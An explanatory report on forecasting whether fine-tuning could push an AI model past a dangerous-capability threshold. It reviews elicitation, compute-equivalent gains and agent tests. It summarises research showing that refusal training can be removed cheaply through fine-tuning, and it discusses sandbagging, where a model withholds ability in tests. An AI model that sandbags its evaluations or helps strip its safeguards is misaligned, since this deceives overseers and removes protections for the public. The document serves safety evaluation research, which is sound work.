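# Estimating whether fine-tuning could push an AI model past a safety threshold

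## What it means for a fine-tuned model to cross a threshold

Developers of the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. Many developers have also published rules that require them to add stronger safeguards or hold a model back once it reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model, can make a model better at the tested tasks, so one that was below a threshold when tested may be above it a few months later. The problem is to estimate how likely that is.

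Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a harmless example of how much fine-tuning can raise a model's score. Cursor, which makes programming software, took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and trained it further for programming. On CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its own engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and the resulting model, Composer 2, scored 61.3. If programming were a dangerous skill and a score of 50 called for new safeguards, a tester would have correctly cleared Kimi K2.5, and another company would then have trained it past the threshold.

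The gain was much smaller on other tests. On Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, Composer 2 scored 61.7, while Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3 in Cursor's set-up and 50.8 according to its developer, so the gain was 11 to 14 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of bug fixes in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7 against a reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5. Cursor had designed its training tasks to resemble its users' work, and the gain was largest, at 25 points, on the test that resembled that work most. Someone training a model for a harmful purpose would presumably choose the training tasks just as carefully.

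### From a threshold to a test score

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a level of ability at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's power to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. Neither definition includes a test score, so someone still has to decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count, and then find a measurable proxy for that help.

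Developers can't ask amateurs to build a weapon, so they use proxy evaluations, which are safer or simpler tests that stand in for the dangerous task. A model may answer exam questions about the relevant science, or work as an agent on a practice computer network, with a surrounding program (a scaffold) that gives it tools and lets it take many steps. The most expensive proxies have volunteers attempt a difficult task with and without the model's help. The developer then picks a score on the proxy as its trigger. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide to current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, human expert performance can serve as the marker in biology, and if a novice using the model scores far below expert level, developers may conclude that lack of expertise is still a barrier. The Forum acknowledges that this inference assumes the risk becomes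 unacceptable only near expert level.

The score also depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. This is called elicitation, and it can involve prompting, tools, more computation per answer, or training. Google DeepMind cites researchers who improved results on a cybersecurity test by up to twenty times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) reports that, in the same project, the model exploited 71% of a set of vulnerabilities when given one attempt at each, and all of them when given several. The researchers achieved this with a better scaffold, and any gain from fine-tuning would be additional.

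A recorded score is a lower bound on what people can make the model do. In its framework, OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as a floor "rather than a ceiling". *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluations can never establish an upper bound, because later training or a new scaffold may succeed where the testers failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the weaker claim that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given task.

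The strong version seems right as a claim about proof. But a developer who cannot show that a model will never reach a threshold can still ask how likely a particular group is to get it there with particular means. Developers already act on this sort of incomplete evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

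### Removing refusals and adding ability

Fine-tuning takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example answers and adjusts the model's parameters to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more frequent. Cursor used both, after a longer stage of additional training on code.

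Either form can raise a score on a dangerous task without teaching the model anything about the task. Developers usually train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training leaves much of the underlying ability in place, and undoing it takes little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the earlier findings. Lermen and colleagues reversed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computation, and Yang and colleagues did something similar with only about a hundred examples. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections of a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service. In such cases, fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already had. Training on material from a dangerous field, by contrast, may add ability.

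An invented example shows how the two effects combine. A test has 100 tasks, and the developer will act if a model solves 60. The released model refuses 40 tasks and solves half of the 60 that it attempts, which gives a score of 30. If *r* is the share of tasks that the model refuses and *a* is the share it solves among those it attempts, then

score = 100 × (1 − *r*) × *a*

| What the trainer does | Refused (*r*) | Solved when attempted (*a*) | Score |
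|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 50% | 30 |
| Removes refusals | 0% | 50% | 50 |
| Trains in the domain, refusals remain | 40% | 65% | 39 |
| Does both | 0% | 65% | 65 |

The example assumes that the refused tasks are no harder than the rest. Removing refusals raises the score by 20 points, and domain training raises it by 9. A forecaster who measured the two effects separately and added them would predict 59, just under the trigger. The actual score is 65, because domain training also improves performance on the tasks the model used to refuse.

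For this reason, developers often test a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests. The Frontier Model Forum lists testing such "low-refusal" versions as a good practice. In the example, the developer would then start from a score of 50 instead of 30 and only have to estimate how far training could raise *a*.

That depends partly on whether right answers already turn up among the model's attempts, however rarely. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate training that makes reachable behaviour more frequent from training that brings new behaviour within reach. They reserve the word "elicitation" for the former, which is narrower than its usual meaning in safety testing. Their analysis starts from a common version of reinforcement learning in which the trainer maximises the reward minus a penalty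 for moving away from the original model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For any two competing answers, this means that

odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward difference / β)

Suppose the original model gives the right answer to a task 2% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. The right answer earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 148, which raises its probability from 2% to 75%. If that probability had started at one in a billion, the same training would have raised it only to about one in seven million. Repeated sampling before training could have given early warning of the jump to 75%, because the original model had a 73% chance of succeeding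 at least once in 64 attempts.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does more than this in practice. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) sets a strict standard, under which training adds ability only if the trained agent solves some problem that the original agent cannot solve in any number of attempts. Solving a problem more reliably counts as an improvement in efficiency. No experiment can run an unlimited number of attempts. Li and Liu also point out that a language model typically gives almost any string of text a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce almost anything. Ability therefore has to mean what a model can do within some finite number of attempts.

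Results conflict when models get a limited number of attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised single-attempt success by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. The training made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. *KARL* (2026), by contrast, reports that an agent trained from GLM 4.5 Air did better with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen. Cursor likewise found that the best result from several attempts improved along with the average. Both were agents that use tools over many steps, which may explain some of the difference. Sixteen attempts are also too few to reliably distinguish a rare ability from an absent one, because a model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt will fail all sixteen 72% of the time.

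Whether a model has crossed a threshold doesn't depend on whether fine-tuning drew out an existing ability or added a new one, since a model that has gone from 2% to 75% on a dangerous task is more dangerous either way. The distinction does matter for forecasting. Sampling a model many times before training can expose a rare ability, but it gives little warning of one the model will learn from new data. Supervised fine-tuning can teach such abilities when the example answers come from a stronger model.

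### Who might do the training

A model's developer is usually the best equipped to fine-tune it, with access to the parameters, the largest budget, private data and the engineers who built the system. Developers often keep training a model after a round of tests, and training meant to improve it generally may also improve a dangerous skill. Since developers cannot test constantly, they leave a safety buffer between the score that triggers action and the score they think is dangerous. The buffer has to cover whatever the model gains before the next round of tests.

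A customer who fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface has much less freedom. The customer uploads data, and the developer runs the training and keeps the parameters. The developer can reject the data, mix in examples of refusals or withdraw the finished model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that screening training data may be much harder than screening ordinary prompts, partly because data that looks harmless can also remove safeguards. Still, the service limits the customer's budget and choice of methods.

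Someone who steals the parameters escapes this supervision but has to find hardware and staff. A group that can break into a well-defended company probably has money and skilled people, but an employee who copies a file may have neither.

Releasing a model with open weights gives everyone what the thief has. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes such models for others to customise, describes release as irreversible. The people who download a model range from hobbyists to companies like Cursor, and what they can do with it varies widely. Many could afford the $200 it took to remove Llama 2's refusals, but far fewer could repeat Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters and requires a large cluster of specialised chips to train.

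Data is less of an obstacle than it used to be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. The models available for fine-tuning are also becoming more capable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute made no special effort to elicit the models' full abilities and says its figures probably slightly understate what the open models can do.

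Anyone can tamper with an open-weight model after its release, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that a worst-case assessment has to examine the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI ran such a study on its gpt-oss models and describes it in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*.

### The probability to be estimated

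Choose an actor, a budget and a period. Let *M* be the highest test score that the actor could reach by any method within that budget and period, and let *T* be the score that marks the threshold. The quantity to estimate is

P(actor, budget, period) = Pr(*M* ≥ *T*)

*M* equals the model's present score plus the largest gain the actor could achieve by fine-tuning it. A full risk estimate has to account separately for whether anyone will try and whether an attempt would lead to harm.

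The model's score before fine-tuning is itself uncertain. If a model solves 50 of 100 independent tasks, the standard error is 5 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 40 to 60. In the invented example, that interval already includes the trigger score. The recorded score could also be too low because of poor elicitation, or too high because test questions leaked into the training data. The gain from fine-tuning is harder to estimate, and most of the research on this subject tries to measure it.

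A proxy score can overstate or understate the real danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions, which suggests that a high proxy score can overstate the danger. A low score can understate it, because a model that fails a test of one necessary skill might still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested, or the attacker might combine it with a second model that has the missing skill. Fine-tuning can also make the proxy less reliable. Training aimed at the test may raise the score more than the underlying ability, much as Cursor's training improved results on CursorBench far more than on SWE-bench Multilingual.

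The threshold *T* is also uncertain, because it depends on a judgement about when help becomes dangerous, and experts can reasonably place it at different scores. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that thresholds will move over time as society adapts to more capable systems. More fine-tuning experiments will make the estimate of the gain more precise but do very little to settle where *T* should be.

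The probability has meaning only for a specified actor, budget and period. The invented model from earlier scores 50 after its refusals are removed, and the trigger is 60. With no budget, the probability is just the chance that the testers mismeasured the model and it is already past the trigger. With unlimited money and time, the probability approaches one, because the actor could train a stronger model from scratch, making the original model almost irrelevant. Between these extremes, the probability never falls as the budget or period grows, because an actor with more money or time can still do everything they could have done with less. "A 10% chance that fine-tuning takes this model past the threshold" might be accurate for one person with $200 and a weekend but badly wrong for a company with six months.

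*Frontier Lag* (2026) makes a similar criticism of published test results. If a report doesn't state how the testers elicited a capability, its claim about what the model can do is really a claim about one testing configuration. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to match their elicitation to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, although how much effort is enough is still an open question. It also suggests giving results a limited period of validity. Elicitation techniques keep improving after a model's release, often quickly, so the same budget will produce a larger gain next year than it does today.

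### What people could do and what a model holds back

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Josh Clymer breaks a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of risk, constructs a proxy task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates from the result to the original risk. Elicitation can serve two purposes, which call for similar techniques, but it fails for different reasons in each case.

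"Human-bounding elicitation" aims to put an upper bound on what people could achieve by modifying or using a model. A team of testers stands in for the adversary, and the result is convincing if the team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Judging this is mostly a matter of comparing labour and skill. Clymer imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try and be more skilled than them.

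The comparison stops being reliable when methods keep changing, because no team can stand in for the whole machine learning research community over the coming years. Clymer suggests either forecasting the improvements or repeating the evaluation as methods advance and reacting if the results show danger. Repeating the evaluation protects people only while the developer still controls the model. After an open-weight release, the developer can keep testing but can no longer withdraw the model, so the forecast has to be good enough on the day of release.

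"Generalization-bounding elicitation" deals with a model that might, without any person intervening, perform worse in a test than in actual use. The model might underperform strategically (sandbagging), have learned an aversion to harmful tasks, or imitate a mediocre human answer when it could produce a better one. Here the size and skill of the testing team matter much less, and the result depends mainly on whether training on one set of tasks removes the underperformance on the tasks of concern. A model could in principle resist this training. In reinforcement learning, for example, if the model never tries its best strategies, the trainer can't reward them.

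In the probability defined above, human-bounding elicitation concerns the gain an actor could produce, while withheld ability is an error in the present score. Both matter when an outsider fine-tunes a model that underperformed in its tests. A small amount of training could then produce a large jump, which a forecast based on how much training a new skill usually takes would miss.

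## Comparing published improvements by their equivalent in training compute

One way to estimate how much fine-tuning could improve a model is to look at how much it has improved others. The published results are hard to compare because each paper uses its own tests, and ten points on a mathematics test may be a much larger or smaller advance than ten points on a test of general knowledge. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computation the original training would have needed to raise the score as much as the improvement did.

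The unit depends on scaling, the tendency of models trained with more computation to score higher than similar models trained with less. This computation is usually called "compute" and counted in arithmetic operations. Davidson and colleagues used the unit to compare post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its initial training. These include fine-tuning the model, changing the prompt, putting a scaffold around the model, and having it produce many answers and pick one.

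### Converting points into compute

The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach that second score.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

The third step is the hard one, since usually nobody has trained a model with exactly *C′*. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from results in other papers. Sometimes a small model with the enhancement had beaten a larger one without it, and then the ratio of their training compute gave a lower bound. Where there was no such pair, they could draw a line through the available scores, on the assumption that every multiplication of compute adds the same number of points. If *R* times more compute adds *S* points, an enhancement that adds *D* points has a

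compute-equivalent gain = *R*^(*D*/*S*)

Their estimate for a verifier uses this formula. A verifier is a model trained to judge answers. Another model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, and the verifier picks the one it rates highest. Early verifiers learned only from whether the final answer was right, so flawed reasoning that reached the right answer by luck counted as good. Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier on human judgements of each reasoning step, which raised the score by about 8 points. In the same paper, a model with roughly 200 times more training compute scored 72% with the older kind of verifier, while the smaller model scored 52%. So 200 times more compute raised the score by 20 points, and the new verifier was equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

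Because the scores are in the exponent, small errors in them change the gain substantially. If the true improvement was 6 points, the gain is about 5, and if it was 10 points, the gain is 14. Training the verifier took about 0.001% of the compute used to train the original model, but people also had to label 800,000 reasoning steps. At five seconds each, that is more than 1,100 hours of work, which Davidson and colleagues don't include in that figure.

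### What the survey found

Most of the enhancements in the survey were equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than 5, and some by a factor of more than 20. Fine-tuning typically used under 1% of the original training compute and sometimes under 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost about $50 million according to the survey, those shares are $500,000 and $5,000. Even if only a handful of companies could train such a model, thousands of people might be able to pay to improve it.

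The estimates that involve fine-tuning the model itself vary a great deal with the test:

| What the trainers taught the model | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions; about 1 (no gain) on translation | 0.1% |
| WebGPT: to answer questions with a web browser | About 13 on long-form questions | 0.01% |
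| Programming, from puzzles that models wrote and solved themselves | Over 22 on a coding test | 0.04% |
| Orca: to imitate a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% |
| Minerva: mathematics and science, from cleaned-up papers | About 5 on two tests; at least 67 on two harder ones | 10% |
| InstructGPT: to follow instructions | Over 3,900 in human raters' preferences; none on many language tests | 0.3% |

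Some of these gains are a poor guide to how much fine-tuning would improve a model that a developer is testing today. InstructGPT's huge figure is based on human preferences, which its trainers were optimising for. The programming result compares the fine-tuned model with one that had received no fine-tuning for code. Developers now routinely teach models to follow instructions and use tools before testing them, so the recorded score already includes those gains, and a forecaster who added them would count them twice. Orca's method needs a stronger model as the teacher, so it can improve an open-weight model that is several months behind but not the most capable model in existence.

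By contrast, testers can apply prompting and sampling methods before the release decision and measure the result. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt was equivalent to using more than 26 times the training compute on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, but only about twice the compute on two other benchmarks. Sampling more attempts can make up for a smaller model. AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, did better with a model of 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem than with one of 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. The survey estimates that this gain was equivalent to over 100 times the training compute, though it required 1,000 times as many attempts.

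A few enhancements combine training with sampling. An earlier verifier, by Cobbe and colleagues, let a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion, a gain equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute. Fine-tuning the verifier took only 0.05% of the compute used for the original training, but the system had to write and rate 100 solutions to every problem, so each answer took about 200 times as much compute. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer could easily obtain that much.

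### Where the unit breaks down

The strangest estimates in the survey are for Minerva, which Google researchers made by fine-tuning PaLM, a large language model, on mathematical and scientific text. They also tried majority voting, in which the model solves a problem many times and submits its most common answer. Using a straight-line fit, Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning improved performance on MATH, a set of competition problems, as much as a 1,700-fold increase in training compute would. With voting added, the estimate rose to 1,200,000-fold. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the estimates were 5-fold for fine-tuning alone and 6-fold with voting. Voting therefore appears to multiply the gain by about 700 on MATH and by 1.2 on GSM8K.

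Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that a straight line is the wrong shape. The direct comparison supports the more modest claim that, on MATH, the smallest Minerva model outscored a version of PaLM trained with 67 times more compute.

A large compute-equivalent gain can mean that an enhancement helps a lot or that extra training compute helps very little. In the verifier example, 200 times more compute added 20 points. If it had added only 5, the same 8-point improvement from the verifier would, by the formula, be equivalent to 4,800 times more compute. If it had added only 2, the improvement would be equivalent to 1.6 billion times more.

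When a larger model does worse than a smaller one, the estimate is meaningless. In one dataset, telling models to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) got a value of 0.05 on AQuA, a test of algebra problems, even though it raised the score of the model with 175 billion parameters by more than ten points. The value was low because that model had scored below the one with 52 billion. And if a plain model can't attempt the task, as when an agent has to operate laboratory equipment, *C′* can't be estimated.

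This makes it hard to apply a published gain to a test of dangerous ability. The invented model from the previous section scored 50 once its refusals were removed, and its trigger was 60. Suppose that ten times more training compute adds 8 points on this test. If fine-tuning is worth 5 times the compute, as Minerva's was on GSM8K, the model reaches about 56 and stays below the trigger. If it is worth 1,700 times, as on MATH, the model reaches about 76. Both multipliers come from the same fine-tuning run, and both tests are in mathematics. The conversion is almost useless unless the forecaster knows which of the two tests the dangerous task resembles.

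The published figures are probably also biased upwards. Researchers tend to report the tests on which their technique does well, and they have the most reason to publish a comparison with a much larger model, which is needed to calculate the gain, when their technique beats that model. When several pairs of models were available on a benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the one with the highest gain. Their recheck of chain-of-thought prompting suggests how much this can matter. The original paper implied gains of about 9 or more on several tests, but data from a different set of models gave gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. They attribute part of the drop to the recheck using less mathematical tests, and part to PaLM, whose largest model was trained on too little data for its size, which made scaling look weaker than it was.

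The gain from an improvement can also depend on model size. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, so a gain measured on a small model could understate the gain on a large one, though in other cases it could overstate it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives an example from that work. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations of training compute, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These results come from the initial training of tiny models, but there is no obvious reason to expect fine-tuning gains to be more constant.

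### Adding up several enhancements

An attacker would use more than one technique. If fine-tuning improves a model as much as 10 times the training compute would, and a better scaffold does the same, the two together may be equivalent to less than 100 times the compute, because they may fix the same weakness. When the AlphaCode team added six techniques one after another, the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six steps lowered it slightly. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining enhancements, but found too few studies to say how strong the effect is.

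A few months later, in March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to derive a trend from the survey in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They were working on risk assessments for SaferAI and wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model would become as people applied techniques invented after its release. A developer has to answer nearly the same question before publishing a model's parameters.

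They began by shrinking each gain to fit an imaginary "average task". WebGPT's gain on question answering, which they put at 20, became 8 because it helped with only some kinds of task. To allow for overlap, they raised the smaller of two gains to a power between zero and one before multiplying. For tools, they started with WebGPT's 8, added a text-retrieval method worth 2 with an exponent of 0.2, and then Toolformer, worth 7, with an exponent of 0.3:

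8 × 2^0.2 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16

Plain multiplication would have given 112. They then combined five categories (tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and fine-tuning data) by ranking them from largest to smallest and giving them exponents of 1, *m*, *m*² and so on, with *m* set to 0.6.

The result depends heavily on the choice of *m*. By late 2023, Lifland and colleagues' totals for the five categories were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which multiply to about 860 million. The formula gives roughly 1,200 when *m* is 0.3, 45,000 when it is 0.6, and 2.4 million when it is 0.8. They chose 0.6 largely by intuition and considered every value from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible.

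The resulting trend was a tenfold gain per year, with a range of 4-fold to 40-fold across those values of *m*. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously. Their best evidence on how techniques combine came from one test, HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts to answer. Two agent scaffolds were equivalent to about 4 and 400 times the compute separately and about 1,850 times together, slightly more than the product of the two. This surprised the forecasters, who had expected the two to overlap heavily, but they had converted points to compute using the scores of only two models.

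Even a well-measured trend would be hard to extend. Lifland and colleagues point out that no enhancement could realistically make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so gains on a fixed model must eventually level off. People were also spending more compute on enhancements each year, so part of the apparent progress came from larger budgets. A forecast for an actor with a fixed budget would have to remove that part, but Lifland and colleagues had no data for doing so.

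They concluded that the data were insufficient and that someone should run experiments that hold one model fixed, apply the enhancements separately and together, and measure the results on tests relevant to dangerous abilities. They also came to doubt equivalent training compute as a unit, and tentatively recommended forecasting raw scores instead. The work is a draft with many admitted guesses, but this advice has held up better than the tenfold figure.

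Anthropic used the same kind of number in its 2024 safety policy. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion that quotes the policy, the company assumed post-training enhancements were worth a further factor of 3 each year and called this an "informal estimate".

### Reasoning models

The surveys of 2023 and early 2024 came before the largest recent change in post-training. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as this training did in some of the earliest reasoning models.

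Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their training compute, because a straight line would eventually exceed 100%. It used the curve to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Across several tests and model pairs, including two of Anthropic's Claude models, the central estimate was around 10 times, and the plausible range for the Claude pair was 1 to 100 times. Part of the uncertainty arises because companies rarely disclose which base model they trained into which reasoning model.

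Only part of that gain came from training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let Epoch AI separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each. The split is imprecise because the model wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking off. If a tester already lets a model think at length, the test results include part of the tenfold gain, and only the rest belongs in a forecast of what further training could do.

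The gains were broader than most of those in the 2023 survey. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. The largest gains tended to be on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics. This suggests that reinforcement learning would help an attacker more with breaking into a practice network, where success is easy to verify, than with laboratory work, where checking an answer can take weeks.

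Training of this kind uses much more compute than the fine-tuning of 2023. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports an estimate that the reasoning stage for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, used about 20% as much compute as the initial training of its base model. The old figure of under 1% is therefore too low for the most ambitious post-training. Even so, the stage cost only about $1 million, which a small company could easily afford.

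Nobody has a reliable figure for how fast such gains grow each year. Epoch AI's 2026 review found too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. It lists three estimates: one from the 2023 survey, Anthropic's informal factor of 3, and the factor of 10 for early reasoning models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which the gains from post-training levelled off as the compute for initial training and reinforcement learning grew, so another factor of 10 from more of the same training is far from certain.

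Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) finds a much faster rate of improvement, with the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falling 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. But it compares different models, many of them trained from scratch with better data or with help from stronger models. The rate indicates how soon someone could build a replacement for a restricted model, but it is of very little use for estimating how far fine-tuning could improve the restricted model itself.

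### Estimating the attainable score directly

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, come closer to what Lifland and colleagues recommended. They collected scores for about 7,000 models, most of them fine-tuned by different people from shared base models, and estimated the 98th-percentile score for a given amount of initial training compute. They chose the 98th percentile so that a few outliers wouldn't set the limit. For models with 10^24 operations of initial training, the estimate is 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. A forecaster can subtract a model's current score from such an estimate to get the remaining room for improvement in percentage points, without converting it into an equivalent amount of compute.

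How much room fine-tuning has to improve a model depends on the skill. Base models already score close to the limit on knowledge tests, but well below it on mathematics and instruction-following. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, fine-tuning would improve a model's score on biology questions less than its ability to carry out a long task.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the limits hold over time by fitting them to older models and checking them against newer ones. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, the limit kept rising as methods improved, and in the earliest comparison too many newer models exceeded it. The limits also reflect what people have tried on public tests, mostly for ordinary purposes. Few of them had reason to train a model as hard as they could on a dangerous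 skill, so a determined attacker could exceed the limits.

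## Measuring agents before and after further elicitation

In March 2024, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests how well AI models carry out tasks on their own, published a small experiment on a single fixed model, GPT-4. Lifland and colleagues called for experiments of this kind the same month. METR wanted to know how large a safety buffer should be if a developer or a thief might keep improving a model after the test.

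### From a raw model to a trained agent

The test consisted of 195 tasks in 12 families. Among other things, agents had to repair a server, build a small web service, estimate quantities without looking them up, and answer hard science questions using a browser. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task. That was at least ten times what an efficient solution should need, and success rates had levelled off by that point.

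METR tested successive versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold, which let the model run commands and Python code. The raw model, before post-training, solved 5% of the tasks (95% interval ±2 points), and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% (±6 points). The set-ups differed only in a worked example added to the raw model's prompt, so nearly all of the improvement came from OpenAI's post-training, which changed the model's parameters. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best agent made about as much difference.

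The testers then kept the June version and improved the agent around it. They rewrote the prompts and added tools for editing files, browsing and looking at images. In the final agent, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step, and a second copy of GPT-4 rated them and picked the best one. These changes raised the success rate by 8 points to 38% (±6 points), but the gain was not statistically significant. METR fine-tuned only the copy that rated actions, using 8,947 human ratings. The model that proposed the actions kept its original parameters, so very little of this work was the kind of fine-tuning that matters for an attacker.

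METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to dramatically improve a model once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. A plausible reason is that this training has already fixed the easiest failures. A raw model may have the knowledge to repair a server but not follow the instructions, or write its commands in the wrong format. A little training removes such failures on every task at once. The remaining failures, such as faulty reasoning, are harder to fix.

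But the second gain may have been smaller because OpenAI made a large effort on an untrained model and METR made a small effort on a trained one. OpenAI had full access to GPT-4, while METR had only OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which accepted example answers but offered no reinforcement learning and probably adjusted only a small share of the parameters. METR also didn't try the obvious step of fine-tuning the acting model on human demonstrations.

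For some task families, the testers had first tried an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if the agent solved something, which probably exaggerated the differences between agents of about that strength. They had also spent only a day or two on the raw model's prompts, so 5% is probably too low. On the other hand, hacking tasks made up only 2% of the total weight. OpenAI had presumably trained GPT-4 mostly for ordinary work, so dangerous skills that it had not trained may have had more room for improvement.

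A gain that is not statistically significant may still be large. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. The hypothetical model in the first section was 10 points below its trigger, so a result like this could not rule out that the same work would push it past the trigger.

Cursor's later gain of 25 points with Kimi K2.5, already a capable programming agent, is another reason for caution. However, a commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* thinks the gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning to elicit much of the capability that is easy to reach. The commenter accepts that models may still underperform on messy tasks where success is hard to check. To allow for this, a forecaster could assume that better elicitation would raise a model's performance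 on messy tasks to the level it shows on the kinds of task it was trained on. This limit is usable only if the forecaster can tell which programming task is as hard as a given piece of laboratory work.

### Correcting failures instead of training them away

Since there is always another technique to try, METR also wrote guidelines for estimating what a moderate amount of further elicitation could achieve without doing all of it. The tester first fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, gives it a good scaffold, and improves the agent on a set of practice tasks. The tester then runs it on separate test tasks, reads the failed runs and sorts the failures into three kinds:

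- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works on almost any task. The model refuses, submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left, or never sees the full instructions because of a bug.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or cannot make use of information from earlier in the task.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix on any one task, but the fix may do harm on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, while one that checks less makes more mistakes.

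The tester corrects the spurious failures, either by repairing the fault and running the task again or by counting the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. The tester may correct tradeoffs too, or may try to fix the most important ones on the practice tasks and accept whatever remains in the test.

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It succeeds in 20 and fails in 15 for spurious reasons. Then

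adjusted score = (successes + spurious failures) / runs = (20 + 15) / 100 = 35%

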